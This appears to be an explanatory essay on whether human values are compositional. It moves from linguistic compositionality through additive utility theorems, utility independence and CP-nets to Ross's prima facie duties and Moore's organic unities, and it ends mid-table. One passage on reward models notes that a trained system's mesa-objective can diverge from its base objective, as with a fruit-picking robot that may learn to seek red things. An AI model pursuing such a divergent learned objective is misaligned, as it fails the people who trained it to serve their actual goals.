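# Are human values compositional, and what would follow for AI systems that learn objectives from human data?

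## What would it mean for values to be compositional?

A person's values are compositional if how much they value a whole situation follows, by some fairly simple rule, from how much they value its parts. The idea comes from the study of language, where most theories of meaning rest on a similar assumption. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence, because developers train systems on samples of human judgement and cannot collect a judgement on every situation a system will encounter.

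A *component* is a part of a situation, such as a feature or a consideration, that someone values or disvalues. A *composition rule* takes the values of the components and gives the value of the whole. Values are compositional when a composition rule much simpler than a list of every whole and its value gives the value of every whole. Without the requirement that the rule be much simpler, the claim would be trivially true of everyone, because the list itself could serve as the rule.

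### Compositionality in language

The meaning of "book thieves steal" follows from the meanings of its three words and how the grammar combines them. Linguists and philosophers call this the principle of compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the usual argument for it starts from *productivity*, the fact that people understand sentences they have never met. For example, a reader can follow a new sentence about a thief who prefers short books because they fit better in a coat, but has to ask what "lugubrious" means on first meeting the word. We would expect this difference if sentence meanings follow from words and their arrangement.

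Another argument starts from *systematicity*. Anyone who understands "Ann loves Bob" also understands "Bob loves Ann". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used facts like this to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They compared real speakers with someone who memorises an enormous phrase book. The memoriser could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, since one can learn any entry without the others. No native speaker has gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that related sentences share constituents, and that a word makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

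Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a rival explanation weakens them. Chess notation provides one. The line "Nb5" records that a knight moved to b5 but not where it came from, which a reader works out by having followed the game from the start. Readers can understand endless new lines this way, and recombinations of old ones, although the symbols in a line do not by themselves determine the move. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly treats compositionality as a possible explanation of systematicity that the observations alone do not entail. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Aizawa's argument that compositionality does not entail systematicity either, because a mind could have compositional representations and still be unable to recombine them freely.

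Large language models could also weaken the case for compositional semantics. They can handle new sentences, and if they do so without anything like a compositional semantics, productivity and systematicity are poor evidence for one. Researchers are still studying what happens inside these models. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented as a match for human systematicity. Lake and Baroni had trained it to translate invented words into strings of coloured discs. The network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. This was one network on one artificial task, so the result alone does not show that large language models have the same limitations.

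### What might compose

When the idea is applied to values, a situation corresponds to the sentence, its components to the words, and its worth to the meaning. People do have something like productivity with values. Someone offered a job with a new combination of pay, hours and colleagues can usually say how much they would like it. But the caution from chess also applies, because they may be weighing the components or thinking of the most similar job they have had.

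The main question here is whether the value of an outcome follows from the values of its features. For example, a holiday might be good because it is quiet, cheap and spent with other people.

A complex value such as justice might also consist of simpler values, say equality, desert and fair procedure. This is a question about what the concept contains, so someone could analyse justice completely and still have no rule for weighing a just outcome against a pleasant one.

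Finally, one agent's objective might come from the objectives of several sub-agents. *Hierarchical Agency* gives the examples of corporations with their departments and states with their citizens. This kind of composition could be quite unlike weighing up features. The informal *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that a collective of more than about a thousand people has too little bandwidth to agree on anything complicated, so its objective shrinks to keeping itself in existence. Members who cannot establish what they all value would fall back on the most obvious point of agreement, which is to keep the group going roughly as it is. The notes present this as a rough argument, with a few historical examples as minor evidence. If it is right, the collective's objective is not a weighted sum of what its members want.

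### Three strengths of the claim

A holiday may be lively or quiet, and a person may spend it alone, with a friend or with a cousin, which makes six possible holidays. We assign a value of zero to the lively holiday spent alone, and define the value of a component as what it adds to that baseline when nothing else changes. V(n, c) is the value of a holiday with noise level n and company c, and u(n) and w(c) are the values of the two components.

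The weakest claim is that the values of the components determine the value of the whole: V(n, c) = F(u(n), w(c)) for some function F. The test for this, *substitution*, is to swap a component for another of equal value and check whether the whole keeps its value. Philosophers of language use a matching test for meaning, swapping a word for a synonym to see whether the sentence still means the same thing.

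A stronger claim is that each component is *separable*, meaning that the ranking of its levels doesn't depend on the other components. A person who prefers quiet to noise when alone then also prefers quiet with the friend and with the cousin, and a person who is indifferent between them in one setting is indifferent in all of them. In the formula, F must rise whenever either component value rises while the other stays fixed.

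The strongest claim is that the rule is *additive*, meaning that it only sums a score for each component: V(n, c) = u(n) + w(c).

An additive rule makes every component separable, because adding the same amount to both sides of a comparison cannot reverse it. Separability guarantees substitution, because two levels that tie on the plain holiday must tie everywhere. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the following values for four people show. All four agree on what each component is worth by itself.

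| Holiday | Additive | Separable, not additive | Substitution only | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively, alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet, alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lively, with the friend | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lively, with the cousin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quiet, with the friend | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Quiet, with the cousin | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Quiet is worth 2 and either companion is worth 3, so an additive rule gives 5 for a quiet holiday in company. The person with 9 in that place finds that quiet and company improve each other. The *interaction*, which is the amount by which the value of a combination departs from the sum of its components' scores, is 4. Quiet still beats noise in any company, and company still beats solitude at any noise level, so both components remain separable. (This failure of additivity depends on the sizes of the numbers. If only their order matters, one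 can write 5 for 9 and lose nothing, and there are theorems on when such a rewriting exists.)

The person who rates a quiet shared holiday 1 finds quiet pleasant alone and awkward in company. They prefer quiet to noise by 2 to 0 on a solitary holiday, but noise to quiet by 3 to 1 on a shared one, so noise level is not separable. Company isn't separable either, since it improves a noisy holiday and makes a quiet one worse. But the friend and the cousin are still interchangeable, and every value in the column follows from a rule that adds 2 for quiet, adds 3 for company, and subtracts 4 for their interaction when a holiday has both.

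The last person enjoys the cousin's company in noisy places but cannot bear the cousin's silences. This person rates a lively holiday 3 with either the friend or the cousin, but rates a quiet one 5 with the friend and 1 with the cousin. No function of the numbers 2 and 3 can give both answers.

Values can easily pass the substitution test by accident. If the last person had rated the lively holiday with the cousin 2.9, no companions would be tied, so there would be no swap to try and the values would pass by default. The same is true in language, where substitution cannot fail if no two expressions are exact synonyms. A serious test on values would have to swap parts that are nearly tied and limit how much the value of the whole may change.

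The table also shows that component values are only half of what one needs to know about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, an imaginary language called Crypto-English that is the same as English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings. Synonyms are as interchangeable in Crypto-English as in English, yet someone who knew all the words and grammar would still misunderstand those two sentences. Similarly, someone who knows what a person thinks of quiet and of company still has to find out how that person combines them.

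### When the claim is empty

The accidental pass is one case of a wider problem. Any list of values counts as compositional if there are no limits on what counts as a component, what value a component may have, or what rule combines them. Even the column that fails all three tests can be made to count as compositional in several ways.

One way to remove the contradiction is to count "quiet with the cousin" as a single component with its own value. For languages, Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional by choosing different grammatical operations. Defenders of compositionality sometimes treat idioms as single components too, so that "kicked the bucket" is one long word meaning "died". According to the encyclopedia, this move begs the question unless there are grounds for it that have nothing to do with meaning. The same objection applies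 to "quiet with the cousin".

Another way is to let a component's value be more than a single number. Suppose the value of quiet is a table that lists 2 when alone, 5 with the friend and 1 with the cousin. The rule is then to look up the companion in the table. Wlodek Zadrozny did the same for languages in 1994 by replacing each meaning with a function from which one can recover the original.

The claim that values are compositional is also trivial if the value of a whole can simply be a list of its parts. Paul Horwich pointed out in 1997 that compositionality doesn't constrain what words mean if the meaning of a sentence can simply be its structure with the word meanings attached. Similarly, one could call the value of a quiet holiday with a cousin "quiet, plus cousin", but nobody could use that description to choose between holidays.

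So anyone who makes the claim should fix the components before seeing the values of the wholes, express values as numbers or at least ranks, and offer a rule much shorter than a list of those values. How much shorter is a matter of degree, and small examples don't help in judging it. For six holidays, the additive rule replaces a list of six values with three scores, which saves little. Twenty yes-or-no components make 1,048,576 wholes, and an additive rule covers them with twenty scores.

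Goodale and Mascarenhas make a related point with a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store it is probably as a list, and a speaker who did so would behave just like one who used a grammar. But a list wouldn't explain why all the language's speakers have these four sentences and no others. Similarly, we can't tell from a few consistent verdicts on holidays whether someone is applying a rule or remembering each verdict.

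### Utility, reward and objectives

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, mostly write about value using terms from economics and machine learning. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Every column of the holiday table, including the last, is a utility function, since the definition does not require composition.

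A *reward function* scores states or actions for a learning agent, which tries to maximise its total score over time. A utility function describes what someone prefers, whereas designers choose a reward function to get the behaviour they want. The usual set-up therefore already adds up rewards across moments, whatever rule determines the reward within each moment.

A *reward model*, which some papers call a preference model, is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Typically, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with most of these choices, and developers then train a language model to give answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

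The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects a system. For a language model tuned against a reward model, it is the reward model's score. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a trained system itself uses to search among possible actions, though some systems may not search at all. The two objectives can differ because training checks behaviour only in the situations it covers. For example, a robot trained to pick ripe fruit in orchards where all the ripe fruit is red may end up searching for red things.

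Few papers on learning values explain what they take values to be. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither define nor describe "values", though 90% treat values as measurable. In 82%, preferences stand in for values. To choose the papers, they started from four much-cited papers on training with human feedback and similar methods, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that deal centrally with values.

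The exact percentages are uncertain. The annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22. The choice of starting papers must also have raised the figure for preferences. It is still believable that most papers leave "value" undefined, and this fits what others say about the field. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, begin their review of 172 papers by observing that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in theory and practice, sometimes under the names "reward" and "utility".

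None of this shows whether alignment researchers take values to be compositional. Smart and colleagues report that 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, but an agent can maximise any column of the holiday table. They also argue that optimising for preferences commits a researcher to monism (a single value explains the worth of everything) rather than pluralism (several things are good in themselves). Whether values are compositional is a separate question, because a pluralist can hold that love, knowledge and justice simply add up, while a monist about happiness can hold that happiness depends on the combination of things in a life.

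Composition matters to alignment because AI systems have to apply human judgements to cases that people haven't judged. In a longer abstract of the same review, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. If values compose, and a system finds the right components and the right rule for combining them, then judgements on some situations determine the value of others that no one has rated, much as a vocabulary and a grammar determine the meaning of new sentences. If human values are more like those of the person with the silent cousin, a system could correctly judge how that person values quiet and the cousin, but still misjudge how they value the holiday.

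## When can a preference be written as a combination of parts?

In the table of holidays, replacing 9 with 5 would make one person's values additive without changing their ranking. In the 1960s economists and psychologists worked out when a person's ranking of wholes can be reproduced by giving each component a score and adding the scores. That depends on how many components there are, and on whether the person is choosing between sure outcomes or gambles.

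### Independence for groups of components

A set of components is *preferentially independent* of the others if a person's ranking of the ways to fill in that set doesn't depend on how the others are filled in. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) defines this formally. Let x₁ and x₂ be two ways to fill in the set, and y₁ and y₂ two ways to fill in the rest. The set is preferentially independent if, for all such choices, x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂.

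For a set with one member, this condition is the same as separability. It is stronger for larger sets, because the person's trade-offs within the set must also stay the same. Suppose someone is renting a holiday flat, which may have a kitchen or a sea view, and their children may or may not come.

| | Neither | Kitchen only | Sea view only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the children | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
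| With the children | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose a kitchen, a sea view and the children's company each improve a holiday for someone choosing a flat, whatever the other two are. Each component is then separable. But this person prefers a flat with only the view to one with only the kitchen when the children stay at home, and the reverse when they come. The pair of kitchen and view is therefore not preferentially independent of the children. No additive rule can reproduce this ranking, even if its scores only need to put the holidays in the right order, because the children's company would add the same amount to both flats' scores and could not reverse the choice between them.

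### Three or more components

An additive rule therefore requires every set of components to be preferentially independent of the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reissued 2013) that with three or more components this is also enough, given some technical conditions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly more general version. A continuous additive utility function exists if:

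- the person can compare any two wholes, and never prefers A to B and B to C without preferring A to C (the same goes for ties);
- the levels of each component form a continuum without gaps, as prices and temperatures do;
- the ranking is continuous, so that if a series of wholes approaches a limit and each is at least as good as some fixed whole, the limit is too (and likewise for "at most as good");
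- at least three components make a difference to some comparison;
- every set of components is preferentially independent of the rest.

Wakker states the last condition for a single component. If two wholes have the same level of that component, changing it to the same new level in both never changes which whole the person prefers. Although this version mentions only one component, it covers every set of shared components, because their levels can be changed one at a time.

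The resulting scores are unique, except that one can add a constant to them or multiply them all by the same positive number. If moving from a noisy hotel to a quiet one adds twice as much as moving from a small room to a large one in one additive function that fits the ranking, it does so in all of them. A person's stated preferences between pairs of holidays are therefore enough to determine how much each component matters to them relative to the others.

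Testing every set would be tedious. Ten components have 1,022 subsets, leaving out the empty set and the full one. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that far fewer tests will do, and Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates his theorem. Take two preferentially independent sets that overlap, neither containing the other. Their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two outside parts together are then all preferentially independent too. For ten components it is enough to test nine pairs, namely the first component with the second, the second with the third, and so on. (The theorem needs a strict form of separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which it fails without one.)

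The condition about gaps is more restrictive than it looks, because many of the things people care about come in a few distinct levels, such as whether a flat has a kitchen. Wakker explains that exact conditions exist for finite sets of levels, but they form an infinite sequence of axioms with no straightforward test. Continuity has no observable consequences by itself, but it can have them in combination with the other conditions. Wakker gives an example of observations that are compatible with each condition separately but not with all of them together. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey, who reached a similar theory independently of Debreu in 1964, took an algebraic route that avoids topology. Wakker prefers a version that instead assumes the levels are fine enough to produce exact ties when needed, and that differences in value are never infinitely large. This covers more cases, but it still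 relies on an assumption about levels that perhaps nobody has observed.

The theorem also assumes that the person ranks every combination of levels, including ones that could never occur. Chateauneuf and Wakker's *From local to global additive representation* (1993) relaxes this assumption for some incomplete sets of combinations.

### Why two components need a further condition

With two components, the only sets to test are the two components themselves, so preferential independence amounts to separability. This is too weak. Suppose someone's day consists of x hours of swimming and y hours of walking, and they like a mixture, so that they value the day at x + y plus the smaller of x and y. More swimming is always better and so is more walking, and both components are separable. The person is indifferent between the two days in each of these pairs:

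- no swimming and 3 hours of walking, or 1 hour of each (both worth 3);
- 1 hour of swimming and 5 of walking, or 2 of swimming and 3 of walking (both worth 7).

If an additive rule fitted this ranking, with scores u for swimming and w for walking, the ties would give u(0) + w(3) = u(1) + w(1) and u(1) + w(5) = u(2) + w(3). Adding these equations and cancelling the shared terms gives u(0) + w(5) = u(2) + w(1). The person would then be indifferent between a day with 5 hours of walking and no swimming and a day with 2 hours of swimming and 1 of walking. But they value the first day at 5 and the second at 4, so no additive rule fits the ranking, however we rescale the numbers.

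The requirement that such ties carry over is called the *Thomsen condition*. If (a, t) ties with (b, s), and (b, v) ties with (c, t), then (a, v) must tie with (c, s). Wakker shows that this condition, together with separability and the technical conditions, is enough for an additive rule with two components. Experimenters usually test a close relative, double cancellation, which uses preferences instead of exact ties. On a plot with swimming on one axis and walking on the other, an additive rule exists when stretching the two axes can turn all the curves joining equally good days into parallel straight lines. The condition is named after G. Thomsen, who first proved the geometric result about three families of parallel lines that Debreu's proof uses.

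A third component makes the extra condition unnecessary because it gives the person something to trade against. Suppose the day also has a price, and every pair of components is preferentially independent of the third. Let p be the most the person would pay to go from no swimming to 1 hour. This can't depend on how much walking there is. Since no swimming with 3 hours of walking ties with 1 hour of each, going from 1 hour of walking to 3 must also be worth p. In the same way, if going from 1 hour of swimming to 2 is worth q, the second tie makes going from 3 hours of walking to 5 worth q. So 5 hours of walking alone, and 2 hours of swimming with 1 of walking, are both p + q better than an hour's walk, and they tie. (The argument also needs the price already paid to make no difference to how the person trades swimming against walking.)

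The person who likes a mixture would break one of these assumptions. If the price is subtracted from the value of the day, they will pay twice as much for the first hour of swimming on a day with 3 hours of walking as on a day with none. The pair of swimming and price is then not preferentially independent of walking. Testing preferential independence on three components would therefore reveal the interaction between swimming and walking that the same test on two components missed.

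### Choices between lotteries

So far the person has chosen between sure outcomes, and any numbers in the right order represent those choices equally well. Choices between gambles restrict the numbers further. In decision theory, a *lottery* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and under the standard axioms a person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only changing the zero point or unit of the numbers now leaves all preferences the same. Replacing 9 with 5 would change how large a risk the person would take for a quiet holiday in company.

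In *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995, reissued 2013), Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove describe an agent whose utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy, and 0 for being neither. When outcomes are certain, an additive rule ranks them correctly. Scoring health as 2 and wealth as 1 gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are in the same order as the agent's utilities.

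In a lottery where each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter, the agent's expected utility is 2. In a second lottery, the agent has an even chance of getting both health and wealth or neither, and its expected utility is 2.5. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an agent with an additive utility function would be indifferent between them. This agent prefers the second lottery because it prefers to have health and wealth together.

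A utility function for lotteries can be additive only if the person's preferences satisfy *additive independence*. The person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each component's possible values the same probabilities, however the components are correlated. According to Bacchus and Grove, this condition is also sufficient.

A weaker condition is *utility independence*. A set of components is utility independent if the person's preferences among lotteries over that set do not depend on the levels at which everything else is fixed. Keeney notes that utility independence implies preferential independence, since a sure outcome is a lottery with no uncertainty, but that the converse can fail. For example, someone might always prefer more money to less but gamble with it only when they are healthy. Money would then be preferentially independent of health but not utility independent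 of it. In the example from Bacchus and Grove, health and wealth are each utility independent of the other, so utility independence does not guarantee additivity either.

### Multiplicative and multilinear utility

What utility independence does guarantee is a particular form of interaction. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, shows that if each of two components is utility independent of the other, the utility of the whole is the sum of their two separate utilities plus a constant times their product. With every utility scaled to run from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, this is

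u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first component and the worst of the second. Suppose k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.3. The person is then indifferent between having only the first component at its best for certain, and a lottery with a 40% chance of having both at their best and a 60% chance of having both at their worst. The formula becomes

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂.

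The two components are worth 0.4 and 0.3 separately and 1 together, so the interaction is 0.3. Raising the second component from worst to best adds 0.3 when the first is at its worst and 0.6 when the first is at its best. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, while an even chance of one or the other has an expected utility of 0.35. In both gambles, each component has a 50% chance of being at its best.

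A positive last term thus means the components are complements. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* gives the example of a plane ticket and a hotel room, where the flight is worth much more to someone who also has somewhere to stay. A negative last term means they are substitutes, such as two outings on the same day for someone who would enjoy only one. If k₁ and k₂ were both 0.7, the last term would be −0.4u₁u₂, and the second outing would add only 0.3 to the first outing's 0.7. This person would rather be sure of one outing than take an even chance of two or none. When the last term is zero, the rule is additive.

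Choices between sure outcomes, though, don't reveal the sign of the interaction. In the example with 0.4 and 0.3, the utility satisfies 1 + 2.5u = (1 + u₁)(1 + 0.75u₂). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the outcomes in the same order, so an additive rule would predict every choice between sure outcomes. An interaction of this kind shows up only in choices between lotteries, or in some other measure of how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

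With more than two components, the result depends on which sets of components are utility independent. Bacchus and Grove cite a theorem from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* that if every set is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or *multiplicative*. A multiplicative function is, apart from a constant, a product of one function for each component. Because it has a single constant for all its interactions, either every pair of components must be complements or every pair must be substitutes. It therefore cannot describe a traveller who wants a flight and a hotel together but only one of two outings.

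If only the single components are utility independent, the function is *multilinear*. It can have a separate constant for every group of two or more components, so it can represent the traveller's preferences. But the number of constants roughly doubles with each new component.

Checking whether a multiplicative rule applies takes relatively little work, because *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives only as many conditions as there are components. Each condition concerns either a trade-off between two components or lotteries over one. Keeney applied them to a decision with six components in Mexico City. Bacchus and Grove expect people to be fairly good at such judgements, because they are basically judgements about which things are relevant to which. They offer no experiment to support this, and someone could sincerely but wrongly report that wealth makes no difference to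 how they gamble with their health.

### Overlapping groups

All the forms so far keep each component separable. None of them fits the person who likes quiet when alone and noise in company, even though a short rule gives all of that person's values.

*Generalised additive utility* can represent this person. It adds up scores for groups of components instead of single components, and the groups may overlap. If noise interacts with company, and company with food, but noise and food don't interact, the utility function is f(noise, company) + g(company, food). The scores within each group can follow any pattern, so the best level of noise can depend on the company.

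Bacchus and Grove prove that a utility function has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each *group* the same probabilities. Engel and Wellman (2008) trace the idea to Peter Fishburn's 1967 work. *Conditionally additive utility representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) proves theorems for two groups that share some components, partly because models that borrow from psychology often lack additivity.

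Bacchus and Grove find the groups by drawing a graph with a point for each component. They connect two points if the person still cares how those components are correlated once all the others are fixed. The utility function is then a sum of terms, one for each cluster in which every point is connected to every other and to which no other point can be added without breaking this rule. In the holiday example, lines connect noise to company and company to food, which gives the two groups above.

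The method can miss structure. If each pair of components interacts but there is no interaction of all three at once, the graph is a triangle. The method then gives a single function of all three components, even though a sum of three functions, each of two components, would do. The indifference condition for groups identifies this simpler form, but Bacchus and Grove think looking for that condition directly is probably unreasonable. So the theorem shows what must be true of someone whose values have this form, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find the groups.

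One group can also contain every component. The "sum" then has a single term, which can be any utility function, and the claim is as empty as it is when "quiet with the cousin" counts as one component. The smaller the groups are, the more informative it is to describe a person's utility as generalised additive.

### Conditional preferences

People often find it hard to put numbers on their preferences but easy to say that they would like white wine if there is fish. Boutilier and colleagues designed *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks) to record statements like this. For each component, the person names its *parents*, the other components that affect their preference about it. They then rank the component's levels for each combination of the parents' levels, all else being equal.

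In one of their examples a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup they prefer white wine, and with vegetable soup red. These three statements settle the order of all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The second dinner ranks above the third because both have the same wine and the second has the fish soup, which the diner prefers. The soup preference therefore takes priority over the wine preference, although the diner never said so.

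Larger networks can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. These preferences don't determine whether meat with vegetable soup and white wine is better than fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner has the better main course but the wrong soup and the wrong wine, and the network doesn't specify how much each of these matters. One can still find the best dinner by going through the components in order, parents first, and choosing the best level of each given the earlier choices.

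This procedure needs a network without loops. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one consistent ranking always fits such a network. If the network has loops, there may be no consistent ranking. For example, suppose someone chooses between two colours for their shirt and the same two for their jacket. If they always want their shirt to match their jacket, and their jacket to contrast with their shirt, they can cycle through the four outfits forever, improving at every step.

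A CP-net can describe preferences that are far from separable, and people need to give little information to build one, but it only ranks outcomes, often incompletely. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give outcomes numerical utilities by combining CP-nets with generalised additive utility.

### What each form saves

Ten components with four levels each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 wholes. If one whole is the baseline, with a value of zero, someone with no composition rule would have to supply the other 1,048,575 values. An additive rule needs only 30 scores, one for each of the three non-baseline levels of each component. Allowing every pairwise interaction adds 405 more, because there are 45 pairs of components and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of non-baseline levels whose value could depart from the sum.

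| Form | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Additive | 30 |
| Multiplicative | 31 |
| Generalised additive, each component paired with the next | 111 |
| Generalised additive, all pairs | 435 |
| Multilinear | 1,043 |
| No rule | 1,048,575 |

CP-nets don't belong in the table because they contain rankings instead of numbers. If the components form a chain in which each is the only parent of the next, the person has to give 37 rankings of four levels. If one component depends on all nine others, it needs 262,144 rankings by itself. (How many human judgements one needs to estimate any of these quantities is a separate matter, since one judgement can bear on several parameters and people answer inconsistently.)

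Additivity is one strong form of compositionality among several. A person whose preferences involve interactions between all 45 pairs of components could fail every test of additivity, and their preference about each component might depend on the other nine. Yet 435 numbers would still determine the value of more than a million wholes. Allowing interactions among three components raises the total to 3,675. This approach stops needing far fewer numbers than listing every value separately only as the interacting groups approach the size of the whole.

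## Do philosophers' counterexamples show that value is not built from parts?

Several well-known arguments in moral philosophy conclude that the value of a whole doesn't follow from the values of its parts. Most concern what is good or right rather than what a particular person prefers, but they still bear on human values because philosophers test them against people's considered judgements. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. If those convictions don't fit a composition rule, neither do the values of the people who hold them. Most of the arguments, if they succeed, rule out additive rules but not other kinds of rule.

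### Duties with weights

W. D. Ross objected to the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing, and all other effects are equal. Ross thought one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it.

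A defender of the simpler view can reply that the other effects are never equal, because broken promises damage trust. If keeping the promise adds x units through trust and breaking it subtracts y, the totals are 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,001 − y for breaking it. Ross answered by raising the benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + x + y + z, so that breaking it produces z more units than keeping it, even after the loss of trust. He still doubted that just any surplus, however small, would release someone from a promise. He also imagined a promise between two men dying alone together. Neither could affect anyone's future trust in promises, yet Ross thought the promise would still bind.

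This is an argument for an extra component, and an additive rule can accommodate it. If the promise has a weight of its own, say 200 units, then keeping it is worth 1,200, which is more than 1,001 but less than 1,500. (Ross himself assigned no weights.)

Ross called such considerations *prima facie duties*. He listed seven: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return services, see that people are happy in proportion to their merit, benefit others, improve oneself, and avoid harming others. An act is a prima facie duty because of one component of its nature, but whether it is a duty all things considered depends on its whole nature. Ross compared this to gravity, where each body pulls another in a definite direction and the actual movement depends on all the forces. An everyday obligation can also combine several prima facie duties. In his view, the duty to obey the law comes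 partly from gratitude to one's country, partly from an implicit promise to obey, and partly from the good that laws do.

Ross offered no formula for combining duties like the one physicists have for adding forces. Although his claim that right acts have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness sounds additive, he saw no general rules for how much each duty weighs, beyond saying that promises, reparation and gratitude weigh a great deal. He argued that we can know our duty in a particular case only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident principles. He thought it isn't self-evident, since we are often unsure, and doesn't follow from the principles, since they state only what counts for and against an act. He compared reaching the overall verdict to judging a poem, whose beauty we don't deduce from its separate merits and defects.

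Ross's argument shows at most that nobody can state or prove the rule. A rule could still exist, just as people speak grammatically without being able to write down the grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty, meaning he believed that only prima facie duty follows exceptionless principles. Overall duty would not be compositional in any of the three strengths if it followed no rule simpler than a list of cases, but Ross's argument doesn't show that.

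### Organic unities

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, notes that the simplest view of a life's value is that it is the sum of the values of its days. Adding up days can't explain why someone would prefer a life that steadily improves to one with the same days in reverse order. But that preference could still follow a composition rule, because a rule can take account of order, as grammar does in distinguishing "Ann loves Bob" from "Bob loves Ann".

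G. E. Moore stated the general principle in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole *organic* when its intrinsic value (the value it has in itself, apart from its effects) differs from the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object:

1. Awareness of a beautiful object has great value.
2. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, or none.
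3. Awareness by itself does not bring great value, since people are also aware of neutral things and those experiences may be worth almost nothing.
4. Therefore, the value of the whole is not the sum of the values of the object and the awareness.

Suppose a beautiful object and awareness of it are worth 1 each, and the whole is worth 50. The interaction is then worth 48, and no additive rule fits. But increasing either beauty or awareness could still improve every situation, so both components could be separable. Adding one number for the interaction would make the rule fit.

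A critic could also reply that Moore left out a part. People usually enjoy looking at a beautiful painting but not at a blank wall, so the enjoyment might account for the missing 48. Moore was more confident of the principle than of the example, which he thought would illustrate his meaning even if it was wrong. It is also unclear how to value awareness alone, since one is always aware of something. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle and examines his method of judging things in isolation.

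Moore made two further claims that would be stronger objections. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that adding a bad thing to a good whole could make it better. A component that makes some wholes better and others worse is not separable. He also thought that indifferent things could apparently form a whole of great positive or negative value. If two indifferent parts can make a good whole and two others a bad one, the totals differ even though every part has a value of 0. This would violate substitution, as the silent cousin did. However, Moore was talking about parts that stand in a certain relation, and a rule can include that relation. For example, single notes may be of no interest although the tune they make is lovely. A rule for tunes would then have to assign value to the intervals between notes instead of the notes.

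### Does the part change, or only the whole?

Moore held that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. He thought we may have more reason to want the part to exist when the rest of the whole is there, but that this is because the whole is valuable. He compared concluding that the part itself gains value to arguing that because there are two stones, each stone must be two. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, think that a part's intrinsic value can depend on its surroundings.

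Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example that Graham Oddie took from Kant. Happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates this with the following values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
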